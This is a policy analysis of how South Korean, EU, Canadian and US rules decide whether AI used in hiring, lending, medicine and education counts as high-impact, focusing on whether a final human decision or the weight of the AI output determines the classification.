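# Human review as the test for high-impact AI in hiring, lending, medicine and education

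## What the high-impact label does and where a person can stand in a decision

High-impact AI is AI that carries extra legal duties because it can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. South Korea uses the term in its AI statute, and CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists hiring, lending, health care and the assessment of schoolchildren among the areas covered. The European Union's nearest term is "high-risk AI". Some regulators also consider who makes the final decision. South Korea's government takes the clearest position, saying that hiring recommendations and loan-review aids fall outside the category when a person makes the decision. How much this exclusion matters depends on what the label requires and what the person in the process is able to do.

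### Why laws sort AI systems into classes

Artificial intelligence includes both spam filters and software that marks school-leaving exams, and a rule strict enough for the exam software would be too strict for a spam filter. The EU's AI Act therefore sets four levels of risk, as described on the European Commission's *AI Act* page: nine banned practices, a high-risk class, a limited-risk class, and everything else. The Commission's examples of high risk include CV-sorting software, credit scoring that can keep someone from getting a loan, and exam scoring. It reasons partly that people often cannot find out why a system reached a result, so an applicant may be unable to tell whether the decision was unfair.

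The high-risk class is fairly narrow. It covers AI in regulated products and, in eight broad areas including employment and education, only the uses on a closed list. The European Commission explains in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that the list is closed to spare most systems in those areas the cost of compliance. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission notes, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the Act. High-risk systems can still be sold, subject to conditions.

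The conditions look similar across regimes. Somebody has to assess and reduce the risks, keep documentation that an outsider could check, tell people that a machine plays a part in their case, explain the result, and put people in charge of supervising the system. Canada's federal government scales these requirements to the stakes. Its departments fill in a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which places each system on one of four levels based on factors such as its effect on people's rights and health and how reversible that effect is. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a level I system, whose effects are brief and reversible, needs no public notice, staff training or outside review. At level IV, where the effects are irreversible, the department must publish a review by at least two outside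 experts, describe the system publicly, explain each refusal to the person concerned, train its staff repeatedly and get approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

The label matters most to the person being decided about. If an unlabelled system turns someone down, they may still have rights under privacy or discrimination law, but they lack the notice, explanation and records that AI law would have added.

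Most regimes divide the duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it on people. A software firm that sells a scoring tool is a provider, and a bank that scores its customers with the tool is a deployer. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them and can override a result or stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign people to oversee the systems. These duties have not started yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

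### The same words as a criterion and as a duty

A rule can use "a human makes the final decision" in two ways, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. It can be a classification criterion, which determines whether a system falls into the regulated category, or an oversight duty, which requires people to supervise a system already in that category.

Under South Korea's position, a hiring or loan tool is not high-impact if a person handles the last step of the process. Canada's directive makes human involvement a duty instead of a criterion for exemption. A human must make the final decision when a system is at level III or IV, and the system is regulated whatever its users do. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* expressly includes cases in which an officer has the final say, so the directive still applies when a human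 decides.

The European Commission takes a similar approach. It classifies a system by the purpose the provider intends for it, and because adding a person does not change that purpose, human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Once a system is classified as high-risk, human involvement becomes one of the requirements. The Commission accepts the human role as evidence that a tool performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by writing a human check into the instructions.

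The difference matters when the human check is poor. Suppose an official approves every recommendation the software makes. Under an oversight duty, the official's employer is in breach, and the documentation the law requires may help prove it. If instead any human decision is enough to take software out of the high-impact category, the official's approvals also remove the duty to keep that documentation. A regulator can reduce this problem by counting only serious review, but then someone has to establish that the review was serious before anyone knows which duties apply.

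Timing also makes the quality of human review an awkward criterion. Under the AI Act, the provider classifies the system before it goes on the market. Human review happens later, on the deployer's premises and under its workload. If classification depended on the quality of that review, a provider in a scheme like the EU's would have to vouch for the conduct of another organization's staff.

### Five places for a person

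A city office that grants housing benefit might use software to read each application, score it and recommend approval or refusal. There are at least five points in this process where the office could put a person.

A person can set the software's inputs and limits before any application arrives, deciding which records it may read, what score is high enough, and which kinds of case it must not handle. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the everyday example of a company that lets AI answer customer emails but decides which questions it may answer. These choices affect every case, but the person making them doesn't have to see any applicant's file.

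An officer can review each case, seeing the recommendation on a screen and approving every letter before it goes out. This is the strongest position and the slowest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the review becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises.

Alternatively, the officer can review only flagged cases while the software decides the rest. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, recommends something like this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where a welfare system should alert a human when, for example, tax records conflict with an applicant's declared income. Human review then depends on the system flagging the right cases. The EDPS also warns against assuming that systems will automatically hand over difficult cases. A system may register high uncertainty and still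 decide the case unless its designers built in a way to stop. The officer also never sees a wrong refusal that looks ordinary, because the system doesn't flag it.

A manager can review decisions in aggregate, by reading monthly refusal rates or checking a sample of past decisions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests sampling at a fixed rate, such as 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Aggregate review can reveal patterns that no single file shows, such as a concentration of refusals in one neighbourhood, but only after the decision letters have gone out.

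Finally, a caseworker can hear appeals. The caseworker may well give a file more attention than anyone has before, and can consider evidence the software never had, but sees only the applicants who knew they could complain and had the stamina to do it. Some harm also comes too soon for an appeal to undo. The EDPS gives the example of software that picks out people for arrest and search, where a human looks at the match and the police let the suspect go, but only after the arrest.

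An office can put people in several of these positions at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this, with human review of every case involving large sums or vulnerable people and lighter monitoring of other cases.

### In, on and out of the loop

These positions are usually described in relation to a loop. A human in the loop must act on each case before the result takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while the person supervises and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without anyone in either role. The terms began with machinery and suit it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop where there is plenty of time between decisions, as in planning a trajectory, and a human on the loop where human decisions would come too slowly.

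The picture of a loop is less helpful for decisions about people. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace it with a question about cause and effect: what happens if the person does nothing? If no decision is made, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch and is on the loop. In the housing office, an officer who must click to release each letter is a gate. If the letters go out at five o'clock unless the officer objects, the officer is a switch. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation, published in 2000, treats the difference between the two as one step among many, from a computer that acts if the human approves to one that allows a short time for a veto.

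Baum and Laux's test easily classifies most of the five places. The officer who reviews every case is in the loop. The officer who gets only flagged cases is in the loop for those cases if they wait for the officer's decision, and plays no part in the others. "In the loop" therefore describes a particular decision and can mislead when applied to a whole system. The manager who reads the totals is on the loop in their scheme, though the manager can correct only future decisions; other writers call this "over the loop." Baum and Laux also count the person who sets the limits as on the loop, if that person can later revise them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term "human in command" for control at that high level. The caseworker on appeals plays no part in the original decision, but any new decision must go through them.

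If a clerk has to type in each applicant's income before the software can run, no decision comes out without the clerk, so the clerk is in the loop on a literal reading of the test. Yet the clerk may never learn who got the loan. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that describing people as in or on the loop conveys little about what they control, and the clerk is an example. The phrase is unclear partly because it has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the human's responses help to train the model. A legislator who writes "human in the loop" may mean someone who authorises the decision, as in the weapons case, but the wording can also cover the clerk.

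### Who signs, what weighs, and how good the review is

Knowing where a person takes part in a decision doesn't tell an applicant most of what they would want to know. There are three separate questions: who signs the decision, how much the AI output influences it, and how good the human review is.

The signature is the easiest to establish, because a name on the letter or an approval in the log identifies a person who had formal power to decide. It is weak evidence about anything else. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool, so the score appears to have determined much of what they signed. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely this heavily on recommendations to treat the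 system as if it were operating on its own.

The weight an output carries in a decision is harder to see, because the output can influence the decision well before anyone signs it. Canada's scope guide counts a decision as partly automated when the system supplies a summary or a score, or when it settles an earlier step and leaves the last one to an officer. The output can also shape how the officer thinks. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. A judge who reads a reoffending score alongside the case file usually could. Someone who has worked with a predictive model for years may have come to assess risk the way the model does, and may go on doing so even when overruling it.

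Quality of review is a separate question of whether the person would notice a wrong output and correct it, which takes knowledge, information, time and authority. The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act divides responsibility for dealing with it unevenly between providers and deployers.

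The reviewer's bias is only part of the problem. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

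The weight an officer gives a system's recommendations does not show how carefully the officer reviews them. An officer who accepts 98 recommendations out of 100 may be carefully checking a good system or approving a bad one's output without checking it. An officer who ignores the score gives it no weight and can still decide carelessly. Baum and Laux similarly point out that a person who must click "approve" on every case but exercises no judgement is in the loop without overseeing anything, and that a well-prepared supervisor outside the loop may protect people better.

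The three questions also require different evidence. A log entry shows who signed. Finding out how much the output influenced the decision requires comparing decisions made with and without it, or at least tracing which options it had removed before the officer looked. The quality of review can be judged only from cases where the machine was wrong, and someone has to identify those cases independently of both the machine and the reviewer.

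## South Korea's rule that a human decision takes a system out of the category

At a press briefing on 20 January 2026, an official from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the country's AI law, said that a system is not high-impact if a human makes the final decision. The law took effect two days later, and its definition of high-impact AI does not mention who makes the final decision. By a lawyer's account, the ministry's written guideline on what counts as high-impact also treats human involvement differently from the briefing. A firm that sells hiring software in Korea therefore has inconsistent guidance on whether its product is high-impact.

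### The definition and its ten areas

Koreans usually call the statute the AI Basic Act. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. Under Article 2(4), a system is high-impact AI if it could seriously affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and if its use falls in a listed area. CSET's translation gives ten:

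- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- systems for providing and using health care
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgements or evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as employment and loan assessments
- the main operations of transport vehicles, facilities and systems
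- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

An eleventh item lets the government add areas by presidential decree, but it has been reluctant to do so. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, wrote in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the ministry's draft decree of September 2025 added none, and a year later the daily Seoul Shinmun (2026) still reported ten areas.

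Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on the area in which a firm uses it, whatever the firm's industry. In the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, Lee Geun-woo (2026), a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, gives the example of a car-parts maker that comes under hiring because it screens job applicants with AI. Lee also thinks the words "such as" leave the seventh area open to many other uses. Promotion decisions and insurance underwriting could also fall under it.

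This definition does not require the software to act alone. The Act describes an AI system as one that infers "predictions, recommendations, and decisions" with varying levels of autonomy. *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, the Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on what operators must do, defines a recommendation as proposing options and a decision as the most autonomous kind of output, which the system both reaches and carries out. Because high-impact AI is a subset of AI systems, a tool that only recommends can qualify on the plain wording.

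The other half of the definition, which requires that a system be capable of a serious effect, is more open to argument. One could reasonably say that a score has less effect when an official reads the whole file and often disagrees with the score. Human involvement may therefore affect whether a system is in the category, but only as evidence of how serious its impact is.

### Self-review, confirmation and duties

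Under Article 33, an operator must itself review whether an AI system is high-impact before offering the system or a product or service that uses it. If the operator can't tell, it may ask the science minister to confirm. If it already believes the system qualifies, it can start complying without asking.

Firms submit requests online with an outline of the product and its training data. The ministry has 30 days to answer and can take another 30, according to Charles Mok's *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (2026). A help desk gives free advice, but Lee Geun-woo warns that it will not rule on whether a system is high-impact. Lee also warns that a firm concluding "not high-impact" cannot prove it did the review unless it recorded which system it compared with which area and why it thought the impact was not serious.

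If a system counts as high-impact AI, Article 31 requires the operator to tell users in advance that the product runs on it. Article 34 adds heavier duties. The operator must manage risks, protect users, and have a plan for explaining the result, the main criteria behind it and the training data, as far as that is technically possible. People must supervise the system, and the operator must document what it has done. The implementing decree requires operators to keep these records for five years and to publish the supervisor's name and contact details.

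If a firm builds a service on another company's AI without making a major change to how the system functions, the developer's work on risk management, explanation and user protection counts as the firm's own. The developer's human supervision does not count, so each operator has to arrange its own.

The ministry expects fairly light supervision. In the question-and-answer section of its guideline on operators' duties, it explains that nobody has to watch the system around the clock. People may intervene constantly or only in exceptional cases, depending on the risk, and existing staff can do this alongside their other work. But the ministry insists that they have clear criteria and real authority for intervening immediately when something goes wrong.

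These duties fall on "operators", meaning firms that develop and supply AI and firms that use supplied AI to offer a product or service. This differs from the EU's split between providers and deployers. Under the draft decree, a hospital that diagnoses with AI, a company that hires with it and a bank that assesses loans with it all counted as mere "users", according to *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (Sangeun Lee, 2025) in the business daily Hankyung. The Act does not require users to give anyone an explanation. As in the EU, the vendor usually has to classify the software before any customer's staff have reviewed a case, so a final human decision is an awkward criterion.

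The penalties for breaking these rules are light for now. The maximum fine is ₩30 million, about $20,400 by Mok's conversion, and the ministry can fine a company for neglecting the safety duties only after an investigation and a corrective order. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year in which it will, in principle, neither investigate nor fine companies. The US International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Lee Geun-woo reminds companies that the duties still apply during the grace period.

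### The briefing of 20 January 2026

The ministry called the briefing to prepare reporters for the new law. Kim Kyung-man, the head of its AI policy office, wanted to calm an industry that feared heavy regulation. Kim said that more than 80% of the Act's provisions were measures to promote the AI industry and set out a demanding test for high-impact AI (ZDNet Korea, 2026). Under Kim's test, a system is high-impact only if it both does seriously risky work in a high-risk area, such as energy, nuclear power or transport, and runs fully automatically, with no human intervention.

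The ministry said that by that standard, practically no AI in use was subject to the rules. It named one likely exception, self-driving at Level 4 or above, where the car needs no human driver to take over, at least within set conditions. Kim then excluded systems where a person makes the final judgement, giving hiring recommendations and loan-review aids as examples. The broadcaster SBS also reported that the category applies only where no human intervenes, so more than one journalist has reported the condition.

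The rule is practical because a company can apply it before launch by looking at how the process is arranged, without measuring how closely anyone reads the system's output. This is very useful to a small firm without a legal department.

The rule is unclear because "no human intervention" and "a person makes the final judgement" are different conditions. Suppose a lender's software refuses the weakest applications by itself and sends the rest to a loan officer. A person intervenes in the process, so the system is not fully automatic, but no one judged the applicants whom the software refused. The system is therefore outside the category under the first wording, but not clearly outside it under the second.

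Kim's examples fit awkwardly with the statute, because the legislature itself chose employment and loan assessments to illustrate the seventh area. A lender's or employer's fully automatic system could still fall within the category, but the briefing excluded systems whose proposals a person signs off on. It also left Article 34's oversight duty only for systems that start out with no human in them, which is somewhat circular.

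### The guideline's graded test

The ministry published a draft of the written guideline on 17 September 2025 and a finished version on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. It adopted a revision on 29 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). The revision came after the briefing.

An operator first checks whether the system's use falls in one of the ten areas. If it does, the operator assesses how serious the impact is. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee first described this second step in *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025), while the text was still a draft. The operator considers what kind of right is at stake and how far the system raises the risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, above the existing baseline. Bank clerks already turn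 down some people who would have repaid, so the operator of a credit model assesses how much the model adds to that harm.

Operators can use numerical indicators in this assessment but cannot rely on them alone. The firm's follow-up, *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), says they should also consider the system's purpose, functions, context of use, benefits and social acceptability. Neither summary lists human involvement as a separate factor, although "context of use" could easily cover it.

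The degree of actual human involvement is one of five factors that operators consider under the guideline, according to Lee Geun-woo's account of it as it stood in August 2026. The others are how far the risk reaches, how severe it is, how often harm would occur, and what would follow from a malfunction. Lee lists these as factors to weigh together, so none of them decides the classification alone.

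### Whether the two tests agree

The briefing and the guideline set different tests. As described at the briefing, a system was high-impact only if no human intervened, so any system with a person at the end of the process fell outside the category, however serious the stakes. Under the guideline, as Lee describes it, human involvement is weighed by how much the person actually contributes, and other factors can outweigh it. The two tests give the same result in easy cases but differ on the systems that employers and banks are most likely to buy.

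| System | January briefing | Graded guideline, as Lee Geun-woo describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 self-driving car | Likely high-impact | Likely high-impact |
| Software that corrects typing errors in CVs | Outside | Outside |
| Software that ranks applicants, with staff adopting the ranking unchanged | Outside, because a person decides | Probably high-impact |
| Software that ranks applicants, with staff examining each file and often departing from the ranking | Outside, because a person decides | Depends on the other factors |

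Reading "a person makes the final judgement" as "a person really judges" would not fully reconcile the briefing with the guideline. In the last row of the table, real human judgement would still exclude the system under the briefing but only count in its favour under the guideline. The reading also fits poorly with the reported exclusion, which is for a kind of structure, and the structure is the same whether the reviewer spends an hour on a file or two seconds. Kim may still have meant something like this, as an official at a press briefing does not speak with a drafter's care.

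Of the two tests, the graded one fits the statute better. Article 2(4) concerns how serious the effect on people could be, and the guideline requires evidence of that. The press briefing added a requirement that is not in the Act, and a briefing cannot amend an Act. A firm that skipped its self-review because of Kim's remarks would be taking a risk, though a small one while the penalties are on hold.

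### How lawyers read a name in the approval box

Lee Geun-woo advises companies not to rely on the defence that a person makes the final decision. Software that catches typing errors in a CV only helps the person who reads it, but software that scores and ranks applicants in effect picks the ones who fail. If the person in charge copies the ranking, Lee argues, a human name in the approval box will hardly show that the system's impact was not serious. A process that gives the reviewer only an approve button may even hurt the company, since it leaves a record that human involvement was a formality.

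On this reading, a nominal review does not take a system out of the category. Lee's examples are clear cases, but most offices will fall somewhere between the typo checker and the copied ranking. Their staff will look at a score, look at the file and then decide, and they might not be able to say afterwards which of the two convinced them.

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, raised that middle case at a public seminar on 16 November 2026. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports Kang's view that a final human decision does not make classification any easier. If an employee consults an AI evaluation of an applicant or an AI loan score, someone has to find out how much it affected the result. Kang wants a clearer standard for deciding when such a system is high-impact. The ministry had declared such cases settled, but Kang still treated them as open ten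 months after the briefing.

The two lawyers' positions are compatible. Lee explains why a signature isn't enough, and Kang adds that the present rules don't specify how much influence is too much. Kang also had doubts about scope. For instance, it is unclear whether insurance pricing, automated investing or personnel work other than hiring belongs in the seventh area, and a bank that uses AI it built itself might argue that it is not an operator. Kang asked the government to define the boundary clearly enough for firms to predict which side they fall on, not to put all of these cases into the category. Some companies are already considering their own "medium-risk" class for services that may fall short of high-impact but could still harm consumers.

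Edaily's *AI가 내 주담대 심사한다면…어디까지 맡겨도 될까* (2026) includes a similar proposal to examine how much AI actually influences a mortgage decision, on the ground that a person's final approval is not enough.

AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on a user's behalf, make the question harder still. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, discussed them at the November seminar. If a person checks only after the agent has finished, the harm may already have happened, but requiring approval for each step makes the agent less useful. Jeong suggested separating the actions that need approval beforehand from those the agent may take alone. That would tie the human decision to particular actions, whereas the briefing tied it to the system as a whole.

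### Objections from civil society and industry

Civil society groups thought the category was too narrow even before the briefing. Sangeun Lee reports that when the ministry opened its draft decree for comment in November 2025, critics called the regulation "virtually non-existent". They objected that the draft counted only a few specific cases as having a significant impact, and that it placed no duties on the organisations that use AI on people.

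Their example of a gap was Hyundai Steel's plant at Dangjin, where the company had put robotic patrol dogs that critics saw as a means of watching the workers. The system would probably have fallen outside the category, because the draft rules generally excluded surveillance technology that poses no direct danger to life or physical safety. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, complained that the Act, unlike the EU's, bans nothing.

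These objections predate Kim's remarks and are not about final human decisions, but the briefing strengthens them. If the organisation that uses a tool has no duties because it is a "user", and the vendor has none because the customer's staff make the final decision, a rejected applicant has no recourse under this Act. Min expected this outcome from the draft decree and looked to South Korea's privacy law for the real protection.

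Companies complained that they could not tell what the law covered, and the Startup Alliance, which represents young technology companies, found the wording vague. In the Alliance's survey of 101 AI startups, which Mok cites, 98% had no system in place for complying with the Act and nearly half said they did not know its details. SBS reports that startups in surveys named the criteria for high-impact AI as one of their burdens. Mok adds that waiting up to 60 days for the ministry's confirmation could delay product launches.

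Kim's yes-or-no rule was partly an answer to the charge of vagueness, and it would have been a good one if it had been the only rule. But there is also a graded guideline, so a cautious firm still has to do the full assessment, while a less cautious one can quote an official statement if asked why it didn't. At the same briefing, Kim conceded that the Act was not perfect and promised to work on amendments while it was in force.

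### Where the rule stands

By mid-September 2026, the ministry had received only about ten requests for confirmation from companies, Seoul Shinmun reports, although it estimates that the Act covers about 1,800 firms. Firms may have relied on the briefing and concluded that none of their products could qualify. But they may equally have been unaware of the procedure, or seen no reason to invite scrutiny while fines were suspended, so the low number is not evidence that the boundary is clear.

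The ministry is revising the guidelines on classification and operators' duties. An official told Seoul Shinmun that the internal target was January 2027 and that the ministry would publish them in the first half of 2027 at the latest. The ministry has been collecting cases of harmful side effects to make the criteria more specific. It is not yet known whether the new text will deal with hiring recommendations and loan-review aids.

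The Act may also change. In March 2026, two months after it took effect, the ministry convened a study group on amendments. ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법…배포자·딥페이크·안전성 등 '수술대'* (2026) reports that the group's opening list of ideas included a legal definition of "deployer", a government register of high-impact systems, and a narrowing of the category from AI "used" in the listed areas to AI "intended" for use in them. The last change would bring the definition closer to the EU's. The ministry presented these ideas as examples and had not settled on any. It planned to take proposals to the national AI strategy committee in the fourth quarter.

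Staffing is a more immediate limit. The National Information Society Agency, the public body that supports the high-impact AI system, has eight employees on the work, all of whom also hold other jobs there. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*, reports this from a parliamentary audit on 15 October, where the agency's president said he would consider adding staff. Applying the graded guideline case by case takes far more work than applying a rule that depends only on who signs.

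The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. If the revised guideline is delayed until around the middle of the year and the ministry does not extend the grace period, companies could face investigations and fines while the briefing and the guideline are still inconsistent.

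## Rules that ask how much the AI output weighs in the decision

Lawyers in South Korea are still asking how much an AI score has to affect a result before the system counts as high-impact. Some American and European rules already apply an influence test, which classifies a system by how much its output weighs in a decision. Under such a test, a credit model whose score determined the outcome of a loan application stays regulated even if a loan officer signed the decision.

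Asking how much the AI output influences a decision suits the purpose of classification, since a wrong score hurts an applicant only to the extent that someone relies on it. But lawmakers have to specify the amount of influence in words, and reasonable people can read the ones they have chosen ("principal", "material" and "substantial") very differently.

### "A principal basis" in the US federal memo

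In April 2025 OMB, the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued Memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should use AI. It doesn't bind private banks or hospitals, but the agencies themselves lend money, hire staff and treat patients. Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things:

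- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

An AI use is high-impact only if the AI has enough influence on a decision and the decision is serious. Software that assigns meeting rooms by itself does not qualify because the decision is trivial. A spelling checker in an asylum office does not qualify either, because it has almost no influence on asylum decisions.

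OMB also addresses the point on which South Korea's briefing and guideline disagree, writing that a high-impact finding is "possible whether there is or is not human oversight" of the decision. In its explanation of AI risk, OMB includes risks that arise when AI "merely informs" a decision and when the people involved don't know how far it influenced them. An agency with a high-impact use must still arrange suitable human oversight, as well as test the use beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. Where appropriate, it must also give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do all this or stop using the system.

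OMB explains in footnote 27 of the memo that AI can be part of a decision pipeline in a high-impact field "without meeting the definition of high-impact" if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. An agency can't avoid the high-impact label by arguing that a doctor signs every treatment plan, but it can argue that the doctor bases the plan on something other than the AI output. In practice the two arguments are hard to separate, because the usual evidence that a decision has another basis is that a person looked at other information.

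To limit the agencies' discretion, OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, screening job applicants, deciding requests for federal loans and benefits, and, in law enforcement, assessing the risk that individuals pose. An official who concludes that a listed use doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can reverse that conclusion, and the agency must publish a summary of it with the justification, as far as the law allows.

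As drafted, the presumption applies to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the listed areas. But an agency rebutting the presumption would be trying to show that its AI is not a principal basis, so read literally, the presumption has no effect. OMB can't have meant that, because it asks for a written explanation when an agency rebuts the presumption.

### The reasons agencies give

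Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI, so outsiders can see how the test works in practice. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which AI Analytics built from OMB's data file, counts 3,611 uses in the 2025 edition. Agencies designated 445 of these high-impact and put another 110 in a category for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agency found were not. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, puts the high-impact share at 12%, compared with roughly 16% a year earlier for the categories that "high-impact" replaced.

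Those earlier categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, came from a 2024 memo under President Biden. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the memo already used the phrase "principal basis". Under that memo, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) seems to have treated human review as a reason to exempt some systems. DHS (2024) reported 39 uses that affected rights or safety and found that 27 others, which it had presumed to be covered, did not meet the definitions. According to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, a border system that tells people from animals and vehicles fell outside the definitions because an agent reviews its output before acting. Tools that translate and extract information from emails and mobile phones also fell outside them.

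Just Security objected that the whole purpose of the border system is to start a chain of events that ends with agents finding and detaining people. This is a good objection to treating human review as a complete answer, because even after an agent confirms that the shape on the screen is a person, the decision to send a patrol still rests on the AI output.

The stated reasons had changed by January 2026, when DHS published its first inventory under the new memo. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 46 active uses that DHS first presumed high-impact but then decided were not, compared with 51 that it designated high-impact. For most of the 46, DHS wrote that the technology played a supporting role and was not the principal basis for a decision. One is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such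 as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data".

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made a similar argument. It designated two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, while the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) designated 59% of its uses. HHS decided that 13 uses it had presumed high-impact were not. Two of the 13 process documents about migrant children, and HHS's reason for excluding them was that they are "narrowly focused on extracting" data points from text.

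Most of the reasons quoted from the 2025 inventories concern how little the AI does, and human review is no longer the usual reason. The two are closely related, since a tool can only "support" a decision if someone else makes it, but the new wording at least addresses the question OMB asked. The copy of the inventory on DHS AI Explorer's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* lists a tool that searches social media for security threats as high-impact, even though an officer checks its findings manually and the output is never the "sole basis" for action. This applies the memo correctly, because an output can be a principal basis without being the only one.

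VA is a less clear case. Its clinicians use general-purpose chat tools that the department has not designated high-impact. An official told Nextgov/FCW (*VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, 2026) that staff always make the decisions about care and that clinicians "only use AI as a support tool". The official was responding to an earlier warning from the department's inspector general, so this may not be why VA classified the tools as it did. The inspector general's report (VA OIG, 2026) cites research in which the wording of prompts contributed to errors that could influence diagnosis. It recommends that VA consider extending to the chat tools the safeguards it applies to Ambient AI Scribe, which VA treats as high-impact.

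A narrow output can still determine a decision. HHS receives hundreds of forms a day reporting concerns about the safety of children released from its care, and one of the cleared tools extracts data from them. If the tool omits the sentence that mentions abuse, a caseworker who relies on the extract may never open the form. In a very similar entry in the 2024 inventory, the AI also recommended which forms to handle first. The 2025 entry doesn't mention this function. The lower classification is easier to defend if HHS removed the function, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or only removed the description, which would change nothing for the children.

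Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told FedScoop that the phrase "a principal basis" was serving as a workaround, and complained that agencies' justifications run to two sentences. Sometimes agencies give no justification. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has a field for whether each use is high-impact but none for the reason, even though M-25-21 tells agencies to publish one. In July 2026 DHS moved a few uses out of the high-impact class. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS explained one change by describing a visa database as an advanced search function. For a mobile identity tool for travellers, DHS gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had reported earlier.

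### Three readings of "principal"

Even if everyone agreed on the facts, it would be unclear what makes a basis "principal". The word could mean the largest reason for a decision, a reason sufficient by itself, or a reason without which the decision would have been different.

An entry in the HHS inventory is a good test of these rules. The department plans to have generative AI read the essays of applicants for nursing and other health-service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". The tool is not yet in use, and the department doesn't list it as even presumed high-impact. In a hypothetical version of the process, an application can earn up to 50 points for grades, 30 for references and 20 for the essay, and it needs 75 points to win a scholarship. The AI marks the essay, and an official adds up the points and signs the letter.

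An applicant gets 42 points for grades, 25 for references and 5 from the AI for the essay. The total is 72, and the official refuses the scholarship. The AI's mark was not the largest reason under the scheme's weights, because grades count two and a half times as much as the essay. It was also not sufficient for refusal, because an applicant with the same essay mark and full marks elsewhere would have had 85 points and won a scholarship. But this applicant would have reached the required 75 with 8 points for the essay, so the AI's mark is a principal basis only on the third reading.

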